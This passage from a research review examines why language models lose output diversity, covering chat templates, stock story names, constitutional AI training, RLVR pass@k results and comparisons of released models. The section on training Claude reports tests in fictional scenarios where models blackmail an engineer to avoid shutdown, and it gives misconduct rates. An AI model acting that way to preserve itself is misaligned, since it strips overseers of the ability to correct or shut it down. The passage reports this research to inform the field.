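Think also differs from Instruct in that it reasons before answering, which might itself make its final answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of Think's response, which made the model answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the weights and that nothing done when the model is used can undo it.

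Their figures agree for most tasks, where embedding distance changed little or fell, but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the distance between Think's summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail. The summaries also became much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the share that beat the reference fell from 98% to 50%, so much of the recovered variety may have been bad writing. On fiction, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that switching a model's reasoning on or off did not change how often it reused the same character names.

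Removing the chat template is a simpler change to the prompt and has a larger effect. Assistants normally receive a request inside this template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five assistants the same requests with and without the template, keeping the weights and sampling settings the same. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For Llama 3 8B, removing the template doubled embedding distance on a story-completion task, from 0.19 to 0.38. When the researchers asked for random news 1,024 times, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, while the plain prompt also produced stories about sport, health and politics.

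Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the difference. Asking for creativity inside the template helped with some tasks but barely with stories, where a small Llama model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the plain request. Anything resembling a conversation seems to trigger the narrow behaviour.

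These results seem to conflict with the claim that diversity cannot be recovered at the time of use, but both can hold if training taught the model to produce less varied output in conversations. The narrowing would then be stored in the weights but triggered by the chat format, which the test with the empty reasoning section kept. The 2022 experiments with text-davinci-002 were an early sign of this, since the model's random numbers became fairly evenly distributed when the prompt looked like a Python session.

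Dropping the template has a cost, however. Yun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model with SFT and measured both diversity and accuracy:

| Training and use | Story diversity (WritingPrompts) | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Template in training only | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| No template in either | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

Accuracy fell when the prompt format differed from the one used in training. The model that never saw a template kept its accuracy on these two tests and most of the extra diversity, although its advantage on two other story tasks was small and it did worse on HumanEval. Developers may therefore not need the template for accuracy, but they do need some way to mark who is speaking in a long conversation, and tests with a single request don't measure this.

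The study also did not check how much of the added variety was of good quality. A model without the template may stray from the request, and on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the best of several templated responses consistently beat the best of several plain ones. Even so, some of the gap between a base model and an assistant may come from the format when researchers prompt the base model plainly and the assistant through its template, because the two then differ in both training and prompt.

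### The lighthouse keeper

Because Olmo 3's training data is public, researchers can also look for the source of a particular habit. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 replies to five simple requests for a story, such as "Tell me a story", from four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7B Olmo reasoning model. At least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half had a lighthouse. This sameness is both per-input and cross-model, because nearly all of the common words appeared in every model's stories.

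The obvious explanation would be that the models had read many such stories. They had not. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and the stock words were also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Among the 78,958 stories that Hamilton and Mimno found in the data for Olmo 3's later training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share grew with each stage:

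| Stage | Stories in the data | Share with a stock word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| RL | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as tracing the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno are more cautious. They found documents that contain the pattern, but argue that the number of these documents cannot explain why the pattern dominates. They suspect that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, which would leave mild, generic tales about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers. They did not test this, and nobody retrained the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared.

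The mismatch in numbers may be partly because many of the training stories answer specific requests, such as for fan fiction about a particular cartoon, which leave little room for a lighthouse. The right comparison would be with training stories that answer an equally bare request, where the stock words may be much more common. Preference training could also amplify a small share of lighthouse stories. By the formula for the optimum, if raters preferred lighthouse stories to the alternatives 63% of the time and the model initially wrote them 3% of the time, training with a β of 0.1 would raise their share to about 86%.

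The DPO data could show whether such a preference exists, but Hamilton and Mimno counted stock words only in the preferred response of each pair. If Elias appears just as often in the rejected stories, DPO did not directly train the model to favour the name. If the name appears much less often there, the 8% share would suggest the preference that the explanation depends on.

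## Training on AI feedback and written principles

In constitutional training, an AI judge that follows written principles replaces human raters, and the model may also rewrite its own responses to fit the principles. If one judge applies one set of principles to every response, the trained model's responses might become more uniform than those of a model trained on the judgements of many people. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

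### The 2022 procedure

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant recommended an app.

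The first stage is critique and revision. The researchers asked the assistant to identify what was harmful in its response and then rewrite the response. In the wifi example, the assistant noted that hacking is an invasion of privacy and revised its response to advise against it. The assistant went through four rounds per prompt, each with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, along with ordinary helpful responses.

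In the second stage, this new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model received both responses and a randomly chosen principle, such as choosing the response a wise and polite person would be more likely to give, and answered (A) or (B). The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each letter, not only its choice, to preserve how close each comparison was. AI feedback replaced human feedback only on harm, so they combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

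When the judge reasoned in writing before it answered, the probabilities it gave as labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's responses became more extreme. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The formula for the optimum suggests why. At a β of 0.1, a label of 60% turns even odds into 58 to one, but a label of 99% turns them into about 10²⁰ to one.

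Over-trained models still became repetitive, putting phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their responses to harmful prompts, which reduced cross-input diversity. Human feedback had also produced stock phrases. Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant often replied to sensitive questions with lines like "I can't answer that", probably because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The constitutional models were almost never evasive, so the kind of answer raters reward may matter more than whether the raters are human.

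### How Anthropic trains Claude now

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, replaces the list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to rank possible responses and to write training data, including conversations, model responses and documents about the constitution.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of this training. The model first continues text prediction on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. It then goes through SFT on responses that follow the constitution, and finally reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks. The SFT stage still uses data made by critique and revision. In one dataset, Claude drafts a response to a user who wants advice about an ethical dilemma, reviews it against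 the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it.

The researchers tested the resulting models in fictional scenarios in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests are evidence about robustness to a change of domain, although they measure conduct rather than correctness. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, all showing good behaviour, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts that included better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these, with about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. The advice dataset did as well with 3 million tokens, even though the user, not the AI, faces the dilemmas in it. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour.

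Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. Yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. The two models differ in other ways, but this looks like a typical problem with benchmark optimisation, where a good result on a known test hides a problem elsewhere. However, Kutasov and colleagues compared datasets, so we can't tell from their results whether human feedback would have made Claude more or less robust.

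### Why AI feedback might narrow outputs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI does. The optimal policy amplifies the majority preference in either case, so the effect on diversity depends on how lopsided the probabilities are. AI preferences may well be more lopsided than human ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the success of AI feedback to its consistency, since it avoids the noise, fatigue and disagreement of human annotators.

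That consistency is a drawback for diversity. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and an AI judge trained on their preferences picks A 95% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model should give answer A 60% of the time with the human labels and 95% with the AI labels. A lower β would raise both shares. The difference would disappear if the judge output a calibrated probability of 60%, which is another reason to record probabilities instead of choices.

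AI judges also share biases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews studies which found that they favour longer answers, answers from their own model family and whichever answer comes first. Randomising the order removes the last bias on average, but the other two push all models trained with the same judge in the same direction. One remedy Song lists is to use several different models as judges.

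Self-generated data could also narrow outputs, because a model trained on its own revisions learns mostly from the kinds of response it already writes.

### Why it need not

A set of principles is easier to vary than a pool of human raters. Bai and colleagues drew theirs at random partly for this reason, but their evidence that it helped is weak. They state in a figure caption that using more principles made the revised responses more diverse, while in the main text they say only that they expected this and did not study it quantitatively.

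Different groups could also have different constitutions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) includes a prompt for this purpose that discourages the judge from relying on its own knowledge of what people prefer. Training a single model on the pooled labels would still amplify the preferences that most of the constitutions share, so each group may need its own model, or at least its own reward model, to preserve the differences.

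Another prompt in *Inverse Constitutional AI* tells the judge to choose at random when none of its rules apply. This could protect variety in matters the constitution does not cover. If the judge is indifferent between two styles, training on its choices should not favour either. Human raters can't easily set aside their taste in style, so AI feedback could in principle preserve more variety than human feedback, provided the judge follows the instruction.

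A judge can also reward variety directly. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether responses differed in ways that mattered for the task, and training with these judgements generally increased the number of meaningfully different responses. Ordinary preference training did not reduce this number and sometimes raised it. But the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been through preference training, so it may have had little diversity left to lose.

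### Comparing simulated people with real ones

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), the study most often cited for a loss of diversity under AI feedback, compares models with human populations. It examines conceptual diversity, which is variation in how individuals understand the same word. A model could give many different answers without this variation if every simulated person had the same concept but answered inconsistently.

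In their first task, people had chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. Murthy and colleagues asked models for colour codes instead, again twice for each of 150 simulated people. For each word, they compared the distance between one person's two colours with the average distance between different people's colours:

score = average over people of |own distance − population distance| / √2

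No model came close to the human average of 15.82. Preference-trained models scored 0.495 lower than the other models on average. This difference is statistically significant but only about 3% of the human average, so preference training explains little of the gap between models and people.

As written, the formula also fails to distinguish people who hold different concepts from people who answer inconsistently. Suppose half of a population always picks red and the other half always picks blue. Each person's own distance is zero, and the population distance is half the distance from red to blue. Now suppose everyone instead chooses between red and blue by tossing a coin each time. Each person's own distance is either zero or the full distance from red to blue, and both values differ from the population distance by the same amount as before. The two populations therefore get the same score,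 although only the first contains people with different concepts. This may be why placing irrelevant or scrambled text before the question raised diversity more than describing a person's age, job and home town did.

The second task is better at detecting real differences. People had answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and a clustering model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. It was much lower for most models, and preference training lowered it by a further 8 percentage points on average. Pairs of simulated people agreed no more often than pairs of real people, but their disagreements rarely formed clusters, so much of the variation seems to have been noise. Unlike people, the models also did not show more diversity about politicians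 than about animals. Olmo 3 similarly lost most of its variety on contested topics during its later training.

These results cannot tell us whether human or AI feedback does more damage. Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of models, all with 7 billion parameters, but had to leave out two of the comparison models because they gave too many invalid answers:

| Comparison model | Preference-trained model | Feedback | Colour task | Similarity task |
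|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | Starling | AI | both usable | both usable |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI | both usable | both usable |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI | both usable | both usable |
| Tulu | Tulu-DPO | AI | no baseline | both usable |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | human | no baseline | no baseline |

The only pair with human feedback was left without a baseline in both tasks. Llama 2 Chat and Tulu-DPO share a base model, but they differ in SFT data and training algorithm as well as feedback source. In the table, "AI feedback" means only that an AI supplied the preferences, so the study does not test constitutional training in particular.

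### One constitution for three models

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested training on written principles. They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as a sarcastic, poetic or loving one. A teacher model wrote responses in character, and the researchers used DPO to train three smaller models to prefer these responses to their own. They then had each smaller model write 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new character, and trained it on them with SFT.

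To measure character, the researchers offered a model two traits, told it to adopt one without naming it, and asked a judge which trait the response showed. From 25,000 such choices they ranked about 150 traits for each model. Training on the loving constitution made the three models much more alike in character, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. But the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred responses for all three models and also judged the traits, so the models may have converged on the teacher's style as much as on the constitution.

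Maiya and colleagues trained models on 11 constitutions, and a classifier could tell the resulting characters apart. This supports the idea that varied principles can produce varied models. The researchers also noticed that the self-generated conversations were much more diverse than the reflections, and that including the conversations in training made the models less repetitive.

The characters held up well when prompts told the models to drop any role-play, but this does not measure whether the models still answer questions correctly. On standard benchmarks, Maiya and colleagues report little change except with a deliberately malicious character, yet their scores for Qwen 2.5 7B also changed considerably with the loving character. Its accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA and rose from 59.5% to 70.0% on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns.

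### A different kind of collapse

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the 2022 procedure on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge and DPO in place of reinforcement learning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and the average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model also sometimes ended a response by repeating a polite farewell with a smiley.

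The repetition Zhang reports occurs within a single response, so it is not diversity collapse, despite the paper's title. Zhang did not measure how much responses differ from one another. Zhang attributes the repetition to repeated emojis in the revisions used for SFT, which is plausible, but left cleaning the data and retraining to future work. Zhang also concludes that small models struggle to improve themselves while larger ones do not, which is too much to infer from one model trained on flawed data.

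### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have kept the base model and prompts fixed, replaced human feedback with AI feedback based on principles, and measured diversity or robustness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares summaries from models trained on each kind of feedback and reports that many were similar. Several summaries from the AI-feedback model ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original posts implied no such question. This hints that the model repeats itself across different inputs, but the evidence comes from reading examples, not from a diversity score.

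In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained human-feedback and constitutional models on the same prompts, but they started reinforcement learning from different models, and crowdworkers compared the results only for helpfulness and harmlessness. To measure harm, the researchers also sampled 256 responses from each model to each of 64 prompts. Anyone who still has those responses could compute their per-input diversity without training any new models.

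An experiment would start every run from the same SFT model and use the same pairs of responses. One run would use labels from several people for each pair, and another would use labels from an AI judge with a fixed constitution. A third would spread the labelling over many constitutions and judges, and a fourth would add random errors to the AI labels until they were as inconsistent as the human ones. If the AI-trained model's outputs were less diverse than the human-trained model's and the added errors closed the gap, the judge's consistency would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, the judge's preferences would be a better explanation. Critique and revision could narrow outputs before any judge compares them, so it needs a separate test against SFT on human revisions of the same responses.

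The researchers would then sample many responses to open-ended requests, score their variety and quality, and separately test accuracy on reworded questions. They should compare models that have moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Otherwise, the type of feedback that produced larger reward gaps would seem to reduce diversity more, even if the other type would have reduced it just as much after moving the model equally far.

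## Experiments with rewards for correct answers

RLVR comes closer than other training methods to optimising a benchmark score directly, because its reward is the same check that a benchmark would apply. If training for scores reduces the diversity of a model's outputs, the effect should appear in experiments with RLVR.

GRPO, the usual algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives every answer an advantage:

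A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.6 and each wrong answer gets −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem produces at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight, while a model with a 1% chance does so in only 8%. Training therefore mostly strengthens solution paths that already succeed fairly often.

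On a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model that solves each one with probability 0.2 has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@16 of about 97%. If training produces a model that solves six of the problems with probability 0.95 and never solves the other four, its pass@1 rises to 57% but its pass@16 falls to 60%. The base model scores higher from pass@5 onward, starting at 67% against 60%.

The formula for the optimum doesn't predict the four lost problems, because perfect training would raise the chance of a correct answer on every training problem that the model can sometimes solve. But the model uses the same weights for all problems, so training that improves its performance on some can worsen it on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports this kind of spillover, in which a model that loses variety on the problems it has solved also loses variety on those it hasn't.

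### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). For mathematics, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. They also tested two models trained on code, one 7B and one 14B, and a 7B model that answers questions about images. They compared each of these with the instruction-tuned or distilled model it was trained from.

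The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

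Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested the model on 821 others and on MATH500, a sample from the MATH benchmark:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
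| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. The paper's comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms doesn't support its claim that base models consistently score higher at large k. All six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, while on Omni-MATH three were marginally ahead and three behind. The narrowing is much clearer after long training, when the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times.

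Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. Part of their evidence is that the trained model's responses had quite low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens. But this test covered only two problems, and an average can hide large differences at a few decisive tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the top-ranked next tokens of a base model and its trained version differed at only about 4% of positions. If a base model gave 40 of a response's 1,000 tokens a tenth of the probability that the trained model gives them, and agreed on the rest, the response's perplexity would be only about 10% higher under the base model, but the base model would be 10⁴⁰ times less likely to produce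 that exact response.

SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Olmo 3's answers became much more alike after the same kind of training, so a model can lose variety and still solve more problems.

### The same pattern after imitation

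SFT does not always help at large k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 30,000 reworded problems from GSM8K and MATH. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. On GSM8K, Gemma's solutions became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning. Reinforcement learning on the Qwen model then raised pass@1, but could reduce pass@k even further at larger k.

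The effect was milder with broader data. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 problems in mathematics, science and code still reduced diversity, but pass@k on AIME rose more slowly instead of dropping.

They explain the pattern through the variance of success rates between problems. If pₓ is the chance of solving problem x in one attempt, then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [ (1 − average pₓ)² + variance of pₓ ]^(k/2)

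As a model becomes certain of one answer to each problem, right or wrong, the values of pₓ move towards 0 and 1, their variance rises and this limit falls. The limit is exact at k = 2 but very loose at larger k. For the trained model in the ten-problem example, the limit on pass@16 is 99.9%, but the true figure is 60%. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on how many problems the model has almost no chance of solving, and the variance is only a rough guide to that number.

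Dang and colleagues also analyse reinforcement learning in a simple setting with several equally good strategies and one bad one. They prove that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, training always settles on a single good strategy, because whichever one gets an early lead is sampled and rewarded more often. GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with 1 and 2 fit this pattern, although most of those runs had a penalty. With a penalty, Dang and colleagues prove that the good strategies keep their starting proportions, which agrees with the formula for the optimum.

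The penalty worked less well in practice. When Yue and colleagues added it at a strength of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell well below that of the run without it. In Kirk and colleagues' earlier RLHF experiments, a stronger penalty also failed to preserve variety.

### What a success in hundreds of attempts is worth

At large k, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but one whose wrong answers vary more will hit the right number by chance more often.

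To address this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 problems had at least one valid solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the code results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

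Even so, one of the two base-model solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer partly by luck. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four listed items. The model uses the right formula, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model gets the correct answer, 73.

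Some of the gain at small k also comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mainly improved the format of answers, and that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. It then examined 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the 1.5B base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5%. This fits the view that RLVR makes existing solutions more reliable, though problems with that success rate were not very hard for the base model to begin with.

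Most users need reliability above all. Someone who asks a question once benefits from a high pass@1, but not from a correct answer that would appear only on the 256th attempt. A high pass@k is useful only when a proof checker, a set of software tests or something similar can identify the correct attempt, and when it is practical to generate that many attempts. Majority voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

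### Longer and broader training

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested the wrong kind of reinforcement learning. The 2025 method ProRL trains for much longer, and its successor *BroRL* (2025) credits it with expanding the range of problems a model can solve. *BroRL* argues for sampling more answers per problem, and proves that this weakens a harmful part of each update that comes from answers the model did not sample. In Yue and colleagues' own test, increasing the answers per problem from 8 to 32 slightly raised pass@128, but the run with 32 answers was also shorter, which may have preserved some variety by itself.

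Long training expands ability in one study and shrinks it in another, perhaps because the tasks differed. Repeating a few thousand mathematics problems dozens of times seems much more likely to narrow a model than training for just as long on fresh and varied tasks.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. These results are poor evidence that rewards alone add abilities, because the new solutions may come from the teacher. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning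 sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

None of these experiments settles the question for frontier models. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the later studies used smaller ones. The companies behind the leading closed models don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't draw the two curves. Those companies may also train on far more varied tasks, so their models may not have narrowed in the same way.

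### The overtraining account

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. For a problem with success rate p, the benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, is 256 when p is zero and almost zero when p is 1/8. So if a model has solved a problem once in eight training attempts, that problem's contribution to pass@256 is probably already near its maximum. The one success may be a fluke, but even a true success rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%. Further updates on the problem can raise pass@1, but most of them don't raise pass@256. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining.

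In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. By the end, problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts had grown from 16% to 64% of the training weight. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% after epoch 5 to 37.7% after epoch 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

This suggests that developers could stop early with almost no loss in performance. However, the researchers also found that with a variant that gives correct answers less weight, stopping at epoch 5 instead of 20 lowered pass@1 by between 2 and 3 points on the same two benchmarks and on MATH500.

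Overtraining explains why most updates fail to raise pass@256, but it doesn't fully explain why pass@256 falls. Raising p on one problem can't reduce pass@k on that problem, so the drop must come from other problems, and explaining it still requires the spillover between problems described above.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the overall decline hides new abilities. The base model failed to solve 265 of 976 held-out problems in 256 attempts each. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, and after 20 epochs it solved 38. By the end of the run, it also failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

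Many of these changes may be due to chance. If a problem's true success rate stays the same and one success turns up in two rounds of 256 attempts, it is equally likely to fall in either round. Chen and colleagues calculate that five successes would all fall in the second round only 3% of the time. If training had changed nothing, apparent gains and losses of any given size should be about equally common. But by the final epoch, only 3 problems had gone from no successes to five or more, while 32 had gone from five or more to none, so the losses are real. The evidence for gains is much weaker, although one problem went from no successes to at least ten, which is hard to explain by chance.

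Chen and colleagues' second test is more persuasive. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. Training could only discourage the wrong answers, which left more probability for other answers. The base model could already solve many of these problems occasionally, since a problem with a 5% success rate produces no correct answer in eight attempts two-thirds of the time. The result shows that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. Whether the model gained a new ability or better access to an old one depends on how low a success rate still counts as having the ability. They ran each method once, on a single training set.

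### Changing the objective

The same derivative shows that training for pass@k means multiplying each problem's pass@1 update by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. Chen and colleagues built a version that allows for uncertainty in p. Models trained with it equalled or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested, but their pass@1 was about 1 to 2.5 points below that of the best competing method.

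According to Chen and colleagues, Yang Yu argued in 2025 that pass@k is better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective. One difficulty is that the objective gives the most weight to problems where p is close to zero, and on those problems the model has hardly any correct answers to learn from. Chen and colleagues also describe work by Li and others (2026) that keeps the ordinary reward but changes the penalty, using a mass-covering divergence (the type that includes forward KL) on problems the model already solves well.

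### Where a solution loses its variety

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured it directly while training Qwen2.5 7B for 200 steps. Diversity of wording, logic and meaning across 32 answers to each of 300 training problems fell steadily, perhaps partly because wrong answers disappeared. The solutions also settled into a few recurring structures, more so on problems from the training data. About 45% of the training problems they examined had at most two structures, compared with 22% of unseen problems. By contrast, the Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all of their diversity, but most of them had barely improved.

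Much of the narrowing happens at the start of a solution. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every solution. In 3B models, RLVR reduced the share of solutions they could find by up to 67%. Token probabilities changed 11 to 16 times as much before the first arithmetic operation as after it. Uncertainty at the start of a solution also collapsed in 7B and 14B models on six mathematics benchmarks, but models that had been through SFT and DPO before RLVR kept it.

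*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested how much these early choices matter for accuracy. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3%. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model had 3.2 and usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word produced 35% of the accuracy gain.

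The researchers then let the base model write everything except at positions where the two models preferred different tokens, and used the trained model's choice there. This hybrid reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, close to the trained model's. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore didn't require all of the lost variety, at least in this pair of models. (The hybrid runs both models at every step, so it is a diagnostic tool and not a cheap substitute.)

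They also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model's distribution, raising the probability of each response to the fourth power and rescaling. This gave no consistent improvement on AIME. RLVR therefore does more than sharpen the distribution, though it could still be selecting among solutions the base model already produces.

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, can miss another kind of narrowing. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gui and colleagues describe it in models trained to act over many steps. The reasoning drifts towards generic templates that have little to do with the input, but entropy stays high because the text for any one input still varies from sample to sample. To detect the problem, the researchers also measure the mutual information between input and reasoning, which is how much the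 reasoning reveals about the input.

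## Comparisons of released models

Most controlled training experiments use small models and narrow tasks. Researchers measure how varied released assistants are by sampling and comparing their answers to requests people actually make. These studies cover many more models than any training experiment, but they give weaker evidence of why the answers are alike.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 real chatbot requests and kept 26,070 that have no single right answer. They chose 100 of these as a test set, Infinity-Chat100, including requests for a metaphor about time and a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They sampled 50 answers to each request from more than 70 models, at temperature 1 with a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens. The main results cover 25 of the models.

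Individual models repeated themselves a great deal. Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79% of these sets of answers the average embedding similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto, which is less surprising because they come from one developer and probably share much of their training.

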